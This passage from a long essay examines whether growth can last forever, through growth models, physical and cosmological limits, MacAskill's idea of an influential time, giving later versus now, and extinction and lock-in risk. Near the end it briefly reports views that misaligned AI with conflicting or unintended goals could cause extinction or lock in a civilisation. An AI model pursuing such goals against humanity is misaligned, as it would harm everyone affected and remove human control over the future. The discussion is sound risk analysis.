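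Roodman warns against extending a curve simply because it fits. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found a hyperbolic curve that fitted nearly two thousand years of world population data and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman suspects that the date was a joke. Population growth began to slow within a decade.

Thorstad is right that a good fit is weak evidence about the future. His argument that ideas become harder to find is less decisive. It shows that β is above zero, but an explosion is impossible only if research cannot grow faster than Aᵝ. As he acknowledges, Roodman and Davidson already allow for ideas becoming harder to find. He replies that small losses add up over many rounds of improvement, but so do increases in the number of AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues are trying to use data to determine which effect is stronger. If Thorstad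 is right that the losses are, growth will probably fade, and that would not make all centuries alike either.

### How short the record of steady growth is

The best evidence for exponential growth is income per person in the United States. Roodman puts its average growth at 1.7% a year since 1820, and Jones gives about 2% for the last 150 years. Jones points out that even after the Great Depression, income returned to its old path within a decade. But at 2% a year, income doubles only a little over four times in 150 years, and a sigmoid whose midpoint was still several centuries away could have produced almost the same record.

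Growth in total output, which Karnofsky writes about, has been less steady. If US income per person grew by 1.7% a year throughout, slower population growth would have cut total output growth from about 4.6% a year in the 1820s to 2.4% in the 2010s. Growth in world output has also slowed, according to Vinding's figures.

Hyperbolic growth is supported by a longer record and has a simple explanation, which is that more people produce more ideas, which in turn support more people. But much of that record is guesswork, actual growth has fallen well below the curve in recent decades, and the feedback through population has weakened. A return to the curve now depends mostly on AI. A series of separate jumps fits the history about as well but gives little guidance on whether another jump will come. Fading growth matches the slowdown since the 1960s, and the theory implies it will continue if research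 stops expanding.

Steady growth of about 2% a year per person may still be the best forecast for rich countries over the next few decades. It is a much weaker forecast for all later centuries, because research would have to keep growing forever. AI could supply the extra researchers, but if their number depends on how advanced technology is, steady growth requires each improvement in technology to lead to exactly the right amount of new research. Growth would fade with slightly less and explode with slightly more.

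## Whether matter, value and the universe allow growth without end

Even if research expanded at exactly the right pace, the economy might run out of material. Karnofsky expects this to happen within a few thousand years. His calculation is a version of an older one by Robin Hanson, which appears in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*. Hanson noted that the world economy doubles about every fifteen years. If it kept doing so for ten thousand years, it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰, but the galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms.

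### One economy per atom

Karnofsky uses a slower rate, 2% a year, and finds that output after 8,200 years would be 1.02⁸²⁰⁰ times today's, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰. He estimates that the galaxy has 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. This estimate is deliberately high, because he takes the highest mass Wikipedia lists for the Milky Way, 4.5 trillion times the sun's, and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom. Nobody could leave the galaxy within 8,200 years without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's world economy.

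The date of the limit depends little on the exact number of atoms. At 2% a year the economy grows tenfold every 116 years, so overestimating the number of atoms tenfold puts the limit only 116 years too late. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, put the mass of the galaxy and its surroundings at 1.5 trillion suns, of which about 6.5% is ordinary matter. That matter contains roughly a fiftieth as many atoms as Karnofsky assumed, which brings the limit forward by less than 200 years. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, a reader who counted only the Earth's 10⁵⁰ atoms still put the limit 5,813 years away.

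Growing from today's economy to one economy of that size per atom would take about 230 doublings at any growth rate. At 2% a year, that would take about 82 centuries, which is where Karnofsky's figure of eighty or so fast centuries comes from. Today's pace could therefore continue for dozens more centuries, but not forever. If the economy doubled every year, the 230 doublings would take less than 250 years, and if it doubled every month, less than twenty.

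Karnofsky's one exception is that there could be more centuries of fast growth if output shrank in others. A civilisation that kept collapsing and rebuilding could grow at 2% a year in infinitely many centuries without its output ever passing a ceiling. Our century's growth would then be ordinary, much as Tabarrok says, but progress would still be bounded.

### Whether value needs more matter

Readers objected that an economy produces value, and value can grow without the economy using more matter. Email uses less material than the letters it replaced, and a smartphone does far more than a 1990 mobile phone with less material. These examples show that value per atom can rise a long way, but endless growth requires either value per atom or the supply of atoms to rise without limit.

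The physicist Tom Murphy argued that energy limits economic growth. He calculated that if energy use rose by 2.3% a year, people would need the sun's entire output within 1,400 years. Karnofsky reads his figures as implying that they would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. Energy use therefore has to level off, and Murphy thought the economy would have to level off too. Spending on energy is about a tenth of GDP today. If GDP kept growing while the energy supply stayed fixed, energy might become so cheap relative to incomes that one person could buy all of it. Murphy thought this was absurd. He concluded that energy's share of GDP can't fall below some minimum, and that the rest of the economy would stop growing once the share reached it.

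Hanson rejects this argument in *Murphy on Growth Limits*. He uses a standard formula from economics:

U = Eᵃ × N¹⁻ᵃ

Here U is how well off people are, E is energy, N is everything else, and a is the share of income that goes to energy. That share stays the same however large N becomes. If a is 0.1 and E never changes, U still grows by about 1.8% a year when N grows by 2% a year. A floor on energy's share therefore doesn't stop growth. But the formula assumes that enough of everything else can always make up for a shortage of energy, which would not be possible in Jones's chain of weak links.

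Hanson still agrees with Murphy that growth must end, because he expects better designs to bring smaller and smaller gains. He imagines a civilisation that has spent a million years improving its virtual worlds, which offered whole galaxies to explore from the start. If the designs improved by 4% a year, they would be a billion times as good after 529 years. Someone with a current design should then be willing to trade it for a one-in-two-billion chance of a design from 529 years later, even if losing left her with one half as good as her own. Hanson thinks it may be possible to create beings who care that much about subtle differences, but humans are nothing like them.

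Karnofsky answers the objection about value in a similar way in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He asks readers to imagine the best second of their lives and to suppose, implausibly, that it was worth as much as the world's yearly output. In a "perfect year", every second would be that good. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, total value would be about 3 × 10⁷⁷ times today's yearly output, and growth of 2% a year would get there in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's own figure is 9,150 years, partly because he overstates the number of seconds in a year tenfold.) If growth continued at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those people would need a year 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

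Karnofsky calls the comparison with atoms an intuition pump, not an airtight argument, and says that somebody might discover a way of arranging matter that people value enormously. But he would expect people who understood value that well to rearrange the galaxy and approach the limit quickly. He sees no reason for them to get there at a steady 2% a year, since that trend is only a couple of centuries old.

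He also assumes that growth is real, so that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever is good about a year's output. Measured growth could continue without real growth. Suppose fashion alternates between two goods, and the one in fashion always costs twice as much as the other. If producers switch to the fashionable good each time, an index that values every switch at the new prices will show a doubling, even though the economy is only alternating between the same two goods. Such growth could go on forever, but it would not make later centuries resemble ours in any way that matters.

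Karnofsky illustrated the value of a future experience by asking whether someone would accept almost certain death for a tiny chance of it. In *This Can Go On pt 2*, Patel replies that income per person in the United States is about fifty times what it was in the Roman Empire, but nobody would accept a 50 in 51 chance of dying to avoid being sent back there. He thinks his own life is perhaps five times as good as a Roman's. He adds that people dislike dying itself, not just missing a good future.

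This is a fair criticism of the gamble with death, though it doesn't affect Hanson's version, in which the loser gets a worse virtual world. Patel is also right that happiness rises more slowly than income. But if every fiftyfold increase in income made life five times as good, 8,200 years of 2% growth with a constant population would still make life about 10²⁹ times as good. The benefit of extra income would have to level off to avoid such numbers. Output could then keep growing, but later growth would benefit people much less than ours has, and our century would stand out again.

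### The number of possible arrangements

Some readers based a stronger reply on the number of ways to arrange matter. The Bekenstein bound, a formula from physics, gives the most information that a region of a given size and mass can hold. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, one reader put this limit at 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits for the galaxy. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible states, so the galaxy could be in 2 to the power of 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ different states, vastly more than its number of atoms.

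Growth of 2% a year could continue for about 10¹⁰⁸ years if value could rise in proportion to the number of states, but it ends much sooner if value rises only in proportion to the number of bits. The same reader calculated that even an economy that began with a single bit would reach the galaxy's limit after 12,395 years. Patel says one hydrogen atom can store four million bits. At 2% a year, a four-million-fold increase takes about 770 years.

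The number of bits seems a better guide to value than the number of possible states. A computer with ten times the memory can store about ten times as many films, even though its number of possible states grows far more than tenfold. Nearly all of those states are noise, and a large number of possibilities doesn't show that any of them is especially valuable. Value might still rise faster than the number of bits. Another reader suggested that a digital mind with a million times the computing power of a human brain might have much more than a million times the welfare, though nobody knows whether this is true.

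A limit on value doesn't require a constant of nature for the most value an atom can provide. Patel thinks it would, and he finds it strange that physics should set such a limit. But there are only finitely many possible 300-page novels in English, since each is a finite string of letters, so by any fixed standard at least one is the best. Sandberg and Manheim make the same argument about matter. If a region has finitely many possible states, its best state can be only finitely better than its worst.

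Growth in a fixed region could therefore continue for an extremely long time, but not forever, because the number of possible arrangements is finite. Toby Ord has cautioned that this finite limit is a conjecture. If it is correct, endless growth would require a continuing supply of new space and matter.

### The simmer scenario

Patel agrees that growth of 2% a year for 8,200 years is too much to expect. His simmer scenario, with its growth of 0.2% to 0.5% a year, lasts 25,000 years because he puts the nearest other galaxy 25,000 light years away. If the galaxy can support an economy G times the size of today's, the yearly rate over that time is

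rate = G^(1/25,000) − 1

Patel tries several values for how much matter an economy of today's size needs. If it needs 10²⁸ atoms, as many as in a human body, the galaxy's 10⁷⁰ atoms could support 10⁴² such economies. The formula then gives growth of 0.39% a year, but Patel says 0.26%. His other figures are also too low for 10⁷⁰ atoms, and all of them fit a total of about 10⁵⁷, which is Hanson's estimate for the solar system. Patel seems to have used the solar system's atoms where he meant the galaxy's, which makes his case look weaker than it is.

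| Matter needed for one economy of today's size | Patel's rate | Rate with 10⁷⁰ atoms over 25,000 years | Rate with 10⁷⁰ atoms over 60,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One atom | Over 0.5% | 0.65% | 0.27% |
| One human body (10²⁸ atoms) | 0.26% | 0.39% | 0.16% |
| All human bodies (10³⁸ atoms) | 0.17% | 0.30% | 0.12% |
| The whole Earth (10⁵⁰ atoms) | 0.06% | 0.18% | 0.08% |

The last column allows for travel time. Sandberg and Manheim say that people would need at least 60,000 years to reach the far side of the Milky Way, so they could not use all its atoms within 25,000 years. The nearest other galaxies are small, and beyond them lies a gap of about a million light years before Andromeda, the nearest large one. Sandberg and Manheim therefore expect little room for expansion over the next two million years. Growth by a factor of 10⁴² spread over that period would average only 0.005% a year.

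Sandberg and Manheim's own estimates lead to similar rates. Turning the whole galaxy into plutonium-239, at over $5 a milligram, would give an annual return of 0.075% over 100,000 years on everything people could invest today. If all the mass in the galaxy instead immediately became human beings, each producing a googol (10¹⁰⁰) dollars of value a year, the return would rise to only about 0.3%.

Once people spread beyond the galaxy, Patel expects output to grow with the cube of time. After 25,000 years on that curve, annual growth would fall to 0.012%. Patel hopes that trade and shared know-how might keep growth exponential even then, but he admits that the speed of light would be a serious obstacle. A message sent to Andromeda would take about 2.5 million years to arrive.

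Patel thinks that with steady change of this kind, no century would stand out and lock-in would be unlikely. But Tabarrok's objection about our own fast century holds even at the corrected rates. If growth during the simmer were 0.39% a year, a century like ours would contain about five times as many doublings as any century of the simmer. The simmer scenario allows growth to last much longer than Karnofsky's three futures might suggest, but it makes the present more unusual.

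### What a civilisation can reach in an accelerating universe

Tabarrok bases part of his case for endless progress on cosmology. He writes that the accepted theory, in which the expansion of the universe is accelerating, allows an unbounded number of computations in a universe infinite in space and time. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman reached the opposite conclusion in two papers.

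In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Krauss and Starkman consider a universe in which empty space has a constant energy density, known as the cosmological constant. Distances between far-apart galaxies then grow exponentially. The farther away a galaxy is, the faster it recedes, and beyond a certain distance, the cosmic horizon, it recedes faster than light. They put this horizon at about 18 billion light years. A signal sent today will never reach anything already beyond it. In a little more than two trillion years, the expansion will have stretched light from outside our local group of galaxy clusters so much that nobody here could detect it.

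Space may be infinite, but each civilisation can use only a finite part of it. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), estimate how much energy that part could provide. They imagine a shell of self-replicating machines that leaves home at nearly the speed of light, turns the matter it meets into radiation, and beams the radiation back. Machines that travel more than half the distance to the horizon can no longer send anything home, so only an eighth of the volume is useful. The expansion of space also weakens the radiation on its way back, so on average only an eighth of its energy arrives. The civilisation therefore receives 1/64 of the energy now inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

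The horizon also emits faint radiation, at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. A computer can't stay colder than its surroundings without spending energy on cooling, and processing each bit takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on the computer's temperature. Krauss and Starkman divide the available energy by this minimum and get a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the entire future. Leaving computers near the matter they collect and having them send home only their results would yield about a sixth as many. Computing power that doubled every eighteen months would reach the limit within 600 years. An economy that began by processing one bit a year and grew by 2% a year would reach it within 14,000 years.

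An infinite universe could contain infinitely many computations if it contained infinitely many civilisations. But civilisations beyond one another's horizons could never exchange results, so none could build on what the others had learned. Deutsch's endless progress requires people to keep correcting and extending existing knowledge.

Finite memory would also prevent unbounded progress, even if a civilisation lasted for infinitely many centuries. A machine with finitely many states that ran forever on a fixed program would eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. Krauss and Starkman point out that a finite supply of information allows only finitely many distinct computations.

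### Thinking more slowly to last longer

In 1979, almost two decades before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, Freeman Dyson argued that a civilisation could keep thinking forever on a finite amount of energy. As the universe cools, it could think more slowly and use less energy for each thought. Suppose it uses one unit of energy for its first million thoughts, half a unit for the next million, a quarter for the million after that, and so on. It can then have infinitely many thoughts with two units of energy. Since living things must also get rid of waste heat, Dyson proposed that the civilisation hibernate for longer and longer periods between bouts of activity.

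Dyson's plan requires the temperature to keep falling. With a cosmological constant, the warmth of the cosmic horizon sets a minimum temperature, so the energy needed for a thought eventually stops falling. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson acknowledged that his scenario fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

Krauss and Starkman think it would fail even without the acceleration. A hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock, which uses some energy while everyone sleeps and eventually breaks. They also consider computers that use almost no energy, which are possible in theory if every step can be reversed. But a mind with finite memory must sometimes erase old memories to make room for new ones, and erasing information is not reversible. *The Beginning and the End* reports that Dyson later defended his main argument by replacing digital computers with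 analog ones, which store information in continuously varying quantities instead of separate digits.

Even if Dyson is right, centuries would still differ in his future. A civilisation that slows down and sleeps for longer would have far more thoughts in a century near the beginning than in one near the trillionth year. The total could still be infinite, and people might not notice the slowdown because their minds would slow down too. Tabarrok could call the centuries alike only by measuring time in thoughts instead of years.

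### If dark energy is not constant

Dark energy is the name for whatever drives the acceleration, and a cosmological constant is the simplest possibility. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey at a telescope in Arizona, measures how fast the universe expanded at different times. In March 2025, its researchers reported results from almost 15 million galaxies and quasars. When they added observations of supernovae and the oldest light in the universe, weakening dark energy fitted the data better than constant dark energy. The strength of the evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernovae they used, which is below the five that physicists usually require to claim a discovery.

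Whether this would help a civilisation depends on how far dark energy weakens. In their 2000 paper, Krauss and Starkman let the main form of energy in the universe thin out as space expands. If a is the size of the universe relative to today and the density falls in proportion to a⁻ⁿ, then at late times

a ∝ t^(2/n)

For a cosmological constant, n is zero, so this formula doesn't apply and the universe expands exponentially. If n is between 0 and 2, the expansion still accelerates, and each civilisation is still confined to a finite part of the universe. The acceleration stops only if n is 2 or more, and the energy inside the horizon may then be infinite. A small weakening of dark energy would therefore not make an unlimited supply of energy reachable.

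If dark energy kept thinning out, the horizon would keep cooling too, which would remove the minimum temperature that defeats Dyson's plan. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the far future of the universe, describes Freese and Kinney's reply to Krauss and Starkman, *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*. The reply argues that hibernation might work in models that go beyond the simplest kind of acceleration.

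Krauss and Starkman think even an infinite supply of energy wouldn't be enough, because a civilisation has to collect energy before using it. A machine that pulls in matter by gravity has a limited range, since the universe's expansion carries more distant matter away. In a flat universe containing only matter, clumps could keep merging, but the largest would eventually collapse into black holes. To collect unlimited energy from background radiation, a machine would have to start with more mass than the visible universe. These arguments leave out what Krauss and Starkman call exotic and uncertain effects of strong gravity, and cover only the collection methods the two physicists considered.

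If dark energy instead grew stronger with time, the limits would be much tighter than with a cosmological constant. The DESI results suggest that it is now weakening. It could fade away or settle at a lower constant value, but only fading away would remove the horizon. Measurements covering a few billion years of the past can't settle what will happen over an endless future, and neither can two centuries of economic data.

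### Deutsch's answer

Deutsch would not accept a permanent limit worked out from today's physics. He thinks every theory contains mistakes, and nobody yet knows what dark energy is. In the last chapter of his book, he suggests that people might one day harness it to keep creating knowledge forever, although their computations would have to become slower and slower. Tabarrok probably got his claim about unbounded computation from this passage.

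Sandberg and Manheim concede that they can't refute the objection that physics may be wrong, but they give two reasons to doubt that it helps the case for endless growth. First, scientists usually add to successful theories instead of throwing them out, as Einstein did when he explained gravity more fully. Second, new theories have tended to impose stricter limits. Newton's laws allow any speed, relativity sets a maximum, and quantum mechanics restricts what anyone can measure. Physics will change, but that is no reason to expect it to allow infinite resources. They still give a very small probability to laws that would.

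This seems a better response to Deutsch than repeating the current limits. In his story about colour television, a man wrongly assumes that a shortage of one element rules out every way to make a screen. Counting atoms may involve a similar mistake, since people might find ways to get more value from each one. But if the theory behind the horizon is correct, no amount of knowledge would let anyone send a signal across it. Deutsch recognises limits of this kind, so he has to hope that the theory is wrong.

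Tabarrok's view requires more from new physics than Deutsch's does. The progress Deutsch describes could be unbounded even if it kept slowing down. But for every century to grow as fast as ours, people would have to travel faster than light or get unlimited value out of a region of fixed size. Removing the horizon would not be enough, because even in an infinite universe that didn't expand, the speed of light would keep the supply of matter from growing faster than the cube of time.

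## Whether later centuries would have as much influence on the future

Even if the physical objections fail and output grows by 2% a year through infinitely many centuries, Tabarrok still has to show that people in every century have equal power over the long-run future. They would not if people in an early century could set rules for every later one.

### What makes a time influential

MacAskill defines a time's influence as the expected good from spending resources directly at that time, not from investing them. He gives a more practical test in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* In the test, you can give some money to one of two people who live at different times. Both care about the long-run future, and whoever gets the money must spend it at once. The more influential time is the one you would rather send the money to.

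Influence in this sense depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill would call someone in 1910 highly influential if they knew what Hitler would go on to do and could have kept him out of politics, even if they chose not to. Influence also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer might have had the chance to set the course of all later history without any way of knowing it. She would have lived at a pivotal time but had little influence, because she could not have turned resources into expected good.

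Karnofsky also thinks it matters how well people can predict the effects of their actions. Ngo suggested to him that earlier centuries might have been more important than this one, because people could have affected the eventual arrival of AI during the world wars, for example, or when the West became dominant. Karnofsky replied that the effects of actions taken then were chaotic and unpredictable compared with the effects of actions people can take close to AI's arrival.

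MacAskill thinks fast growth is the best reason to regard our time as unusually influential. If a few inventions will decide how the future goes, people are more likely to find one while technology is changing quickly. Endless growth at 2% would weaken this reason, because technology would change as quickly in every later century as it does now. This supports Tabarrok's position, provided that there are always more decisive inventions to find.

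Another of MacAskill's reasons counts against Tabarrok's argument. Civilisation is still small, so a given sum of money is a larger share of the world's resources now than it will be later. If resources grow at 2% a year, that share shrinks by a factor of 7.2 every century. If influence depended only on that share, a unit of resources would have the most influence in the earliest century, however long growth lasted.

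People today also live on one planet and can talk to almost anyone almost instantly, whereas a message to the nearest other solar system takes four years. But MacAskill thinks people may stay in our solar system for tens of thousands of years, and light crosses even the asteroid belt in about an hour. Our century would then be only a small part of the period with this advantage.

### Whether later people will know better

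MacAskill counters that people's influence has increased over time, mainly because they have gained knowledge and opportunities. Both will probably keep growing, so later people should have more influence than we do.

MacAskill asks what an educated European in 1600 should have done with money meant for the good of humanity, and he would want her to leave it to us. She typically believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. She could not have known how long the future might be and could have done nothing about an asteroid. She probably also thought slavery was natural and women were inferior to men.

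The case is less clear for 1920 or 1970, but he thinks it still holds. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers began to study population ethics seriously only after Parfit's 1984 book. Even donors who wanted to help people in their own time had fewer good options. In the 1920s, nobody could have bought cheap life-saving medicines for the world's poorest people. By the 1970s such medicines existed, and the eradication of smallpox did enormous good for its cost, but donors could not reliably have picked successes like that in advance.

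Passing resources to later people with better judgement can be justified even if it means giving up some good. In an example from MacAskill, a unit of resources does one unit of good if someone spends it on the right thing, and none otherwise. If we would choose correctly 60% of the time and a later person 80% of the time, we should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of good to pass the resources on.

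*Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a set of notes on MacAskill's paper, raises the possibility that apparent moral progress is only a change in fashion. Societies closer to our own time may seem better because they think more as we do. If so, people in the distant future may drift as far from our values as we have from those of 1600, and we have less reason to trust them with our money.

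If the argument from past experience is correct, endless growth of knowledge might make every century more influential than the one before. There would then be no most influential century, just as there is no largest number. Karnofsky's claim would be false because later centuries would all surpass ours, rather than equal it. But better judgement alone could not keep influence rising forever, since people cannot do better than choosing correctly every time. They would also need an endless supply of better uses for their resources.

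### The difference between spending and investing

Mogensen doubts that past experience supports waiting, first because the evidence mostly compares the present with earlier times. MacAskill says little about whether people in 1600 had more influence than people in 1200, or people in 1200 more than people in 800. Without such comparisons, he has evidence that influence is high now but little evidence that it has been rising. If we reason as though we were picked at random from everyone who has lived so far, we should also be surprised to have more influence than anyone before us.

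It is odd to think that influence rises with time, because causes come before their effects. People in 1600 affected everything that has happened since, including what we know and want. Mogensen explains that they can count as less influential than later people only because the definition of influence leaves out investment. They achieved much of what they did through later people, which could be called the return on an investment.

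The argument therefore depends on a clear distinction between investing and direct spending, and Mogensen cannot find one. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of altruists as investment, but he seems to count spending that permanently changes a society's values, perhaps through its religious institutions, as direct. If all spending meant to benefit the distant future counted as investment, people who care mainly about the distant future would always be investing, so they could no longer ask whether they should.

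Even if the trend were clear, growing influence would not show that anyone should wait. Suppose that spending a unit of resources directly did one unit of good in 1600 and does ten today, and that the same is true of investing it. Direct spending has become ten times as effective, but investing is no better than spending in either year. As Mogensen points out, someone deciding now needs to compare the two options now, and MacAskill's history covers only direct spending. This seems to me a decisive objection to basing advice on the trend alone, though saving could still be wise for other reasons, such as interest.

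### Waiting forever

Money invested at 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. MacAskill adds that if the return exceeds economic growth by one percentage point, the money's share of the economy also grows about sevenfold. Someone who hopes to improve a future of billions of years would lose comparatively little by waiting two centuries.

MacAskill considers the worry that this reasoning would lead people never to spend anything. He answers that knowledge will eventually stop improving much, while every generation of delay leaves less of the future to improve, so at some point the loss from waiting will exceed the gain.

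Neither answer works in an endless expansion of the kind Deutsch describes, because knowledge never levels off and the future after century 4,000 is as endless as the future after century 40. If every century is in the same position, whatever persuades a donor today to wait 200 years will also persuade the people who hold the money then, and their successors after them, so the money will never help anyone.

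The philosopher John Pollock described a similar problem in 1983, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. Good wine usually improves for some years and then goes bad, so there is a best time to drink it. Pollock imagines a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which goes on improving forever, and asks when we should drink it. Any date we choose is worse than a later one. But if we always wait, we never drink it, which is worse than drinking it today.

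Bartha, Barker and Hájek, in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this kind of problem a discontinuity at infinity. A series of choices that each look justified approaches a final choice much worse than the series would suggest. Drinking is worth more in year 10 than in year 1, and more still in year 1,000, but the plan that these choices approach is never to drink at all. Their main example is Satan's apple, which is cut into infinitely many slices. Eve will lose her place in the Garden of Eden only if she eats infinitely many of them. Whatever she does with the other slices, eating one more cannot change whether she loses her place, so she has a reason to eat each slice and ends up outside the garden.

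*The Philanthropist's Paradox* describes a donor with this problem who cares only about people alive when he makes his decision. In 2017 he decides that he can do more good by giving in 2067. In 2067 he faces the same choice and instructs a trust to give in 2117, and the gift keeps being postponed until the universe dies. In an endless expansion, the delays would never end.

A donor can avoid the trap by committing to a date in advance, as Eve could by limiting herself to a thousand slices, or by giving away a fixed percentage each year. A fund that earns 5% a year and gives away 1% of its money still grows by almost 4%, so it can give more every year. If it gave away only half a per cent, its annual gifts would overtake those of the 1% fund after about 140 years. A still smaller percentage would eventually overtake both, so no rate is best, but any of them is far better than giving nothing.

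A fund also could not keep growing faster than the economy forever. If it began at a millionth of the size of the world economy and its return was one percentage point above the economy's growth rate, it would be as large as the whole economy after about 1,400 years. Its share could hardly keep rising after that, so waiting longer would help only if the same share of a larger economy could do more good.

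The risk of losing the money doesn't remove the puzzle either. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that war, theft or bad management wipes out the fund. Its expected size still grows by almost 4% a year, so a donor who looks only at expected good will keep waiting, even though the fund has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

For practical purposes, only the next thousand years or so may matter, because people can't reliably send money further into the future than that. The notes on MacAskill's paper suppose that twenty of those years are good ones to spend it in. Before we look at any evidence, the chance that this is one of them would be one in fifty. That is low, but probably high enough to justify spending something now.

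### Why lasting forever requires an early period of danger

A civilisation can also be lost, and extinction is permanent. If the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is 37%, and the chance of surviving a thousand is about 1 in 23,000, as with the fund. At any constant risk above zero, the chance of surviving forever is zero, because the chance of survival shrinks by the same proportion every century and eventually falls below any positive number.

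Endless survival is possible if the risk falls quickly enough. Let rₙ be the chance that civilisation ends in century n if it has lasted until then, and assume that no century is certain to be fatal. The chance of surviving forever is

P = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the sum of the risks, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, is finite. Because 1 − r is never larger than e^(−r), the chance of surviving the first n centuries is at most e^(−(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)). If the sum grows without limit, this chance falls to zero.

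Conversely, if the risks have a finite sum, a civilisation has some chance of lasting forever. After some century, the remaining risks must add up to less than a half. The chance of extinction after that century can't be greater than this sum, so a civilisation that survives until then has a better than even chance of lasting forever. It has some chance of surviving until then because there are only finitely many centuries to get through, and extinction isn't certain in any of them.

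Merely falling towards zero is not enough, as the second row of this table shows.

| Risk in century n | Sum of all the risks | Chance of lasting a million centuries | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | Infinite | Practically zero | 0% |
| 10% divided by n | Infinite | About 24% | 0% |
| 10% divided by n² | About 16% | About 84% | About 84% |
| 10%, then half as much each century | 20% | About 81% | About 81% |

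In the last case, the risk is 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on. The chance that civilisation ever ends is about 19%. The first century contributes 10 percentage points of that, or over half, and the first three centuries contribute about 89% of the total.

Similarly, if the risks have a finite sum, then for any amount, however small, there is a century after which all the remaining risks add up to less than that amount. So if endless expansion has any chance of happening, nearly all the danger lies in some finite opening stretch, unless there is no danger at all. Tabarrok's assumption that progress continues through infinitely many centuries therefore undermines his conclusion, because those centuries can't all be equally dangerous, even if they are all equally close to the beginning and grow equally fast.

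This makes an early period special, but it doesn't follow that our century is the most dangerous one in that period. Suppose the risk stays at 0.1% a century for a thousand centuries and then halves every century. Civilisation would have about a 37% chance of lasting forever, but only about 0.16% of the total risk would fall in our century, much the same as in each of the next several hundred. The risk could also be low now and peak in century 50.

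An unusually dangerous century is influential only if people in it can do an unusual amount to reduce the danger. MacAskill points out that if nobody could reduce a high risk of extinction, the risk would have no bearing on what anyone should do.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan called a period of this kind the "time of perils". In his account, which MacAskill quotes from *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), civilisations discover science and quickly gain the power to destroy themselves. Some learn to limit that power and survive, while others perish.

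Toby Ord defends a version of this view in *The Precipice* (2020). Mogensen notes that Ord emphasizes nuclear weapons most, because he thinks they raised the risk from human activity above the natural risk for the first time. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, which covers both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. According to MacAskill, Ord attributes almost two-thirds of this risk to AI systems that are far more capable than people and have goals that conflict with ours. Ord expects the danger to pass if humanity acts wisely.

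Thorstad, who also criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion, doubts that there is good reason to expect such a fall. He argues that without one, a high risk makes it less valuable to prevent extinction now, because civilisation will probably not last long anyway. If the risk is one in six in every century, the expected number of centuries that civilisation completes is five. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the risk in later centuries, would raise that number to six. If the risk were 1% in every century, doing the same would also add just one century, raising the number from 99 to 100.

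Removing this century's risk achieves much more if the risk falls steeply afterwards. If the risk is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in every later century, removing this century's risk raises the expected number of centuries from about 8,300 to 10,000. But the fall also has to come soon. If the risk stayed at one in six for twenty centuries before falling, removing this century's risk would add only about 53 centuries.

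Spreading into space might make the risk of extinction fall fast enough to limit the total risk across all future centuries. Suppose the number of independent settlements doubles each century, from one to two to four, and each has a 10% chance of being destroyed in any century. The chance of losing all of them in the same century is 10%, then 1%, then 0.01%, and the sum stays below 12%. This assumes the disasters are independent. MacAskill thinks settling other planets might not reduce the risk by much, since an AI capable of killing everyone on one planet could probably do the same on two without much more difficulty. Settlements protect against asteroids, but he puts the chance of a major impact at only about one in a hundred million a year.

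Ord and Thorstad disagree about how soon and how far the risk will fall, and about whether there is good reason to expect it to fall at all. Tabarrok needs the risk to fall eventually, and quickly enough for its sum to be finite, though he doesn't need Ord to be right about this century. If Thorstad is right that nobody has given a good reason to expect such a fall, we have no good reason to expect endless expansion either.

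### Lock-in

Lock-in could also happen only once, if it were permanent. Unlike extinction, it would not stop growth. Output could double every 35 years forever in a civilisation whose values and rulers never changed, and no one born after the lock-in could change them.

If the chance of lock-in is 10% a century, there is a 65% chance that it happens within ten centuries. People in the century after that have only a 35% chance of still being able to decide how they want to live. By the hundredth century, that chance falls to about one in 34,000. People in earlier centuries are more likely to have this freedom, even though the chance of lock-in is the same in every century that still has it.

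MacAskill leaves the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in out of his comparison of influence. He follows a model by the economist Philip Trammell in which this risk is a reason to discount the future, separate from how much good resources can do at a given time. The notes on MacAskill's paper call this choice weird. It shouldn't affect what a donor does, as long as she accounts for the risk somewhere. But ranking centuries by influence in MacAskill's sense could be misleading, because the century ranked first might be one that will probably come after extinction or lock-in.

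Karnofsky bases his case for a lock-in this century on the reasons past regimes have not lasted. Rulers age and die, rivals defeat them, and the world changes in ways they can't control. Digital people, copies of human minds running on computers, would not have to age. Whoever controlled the computers might be able to program the digital people's surroundings so that certain things could never change. An AI with goals its makers never intended might also create a civilisation this stable.

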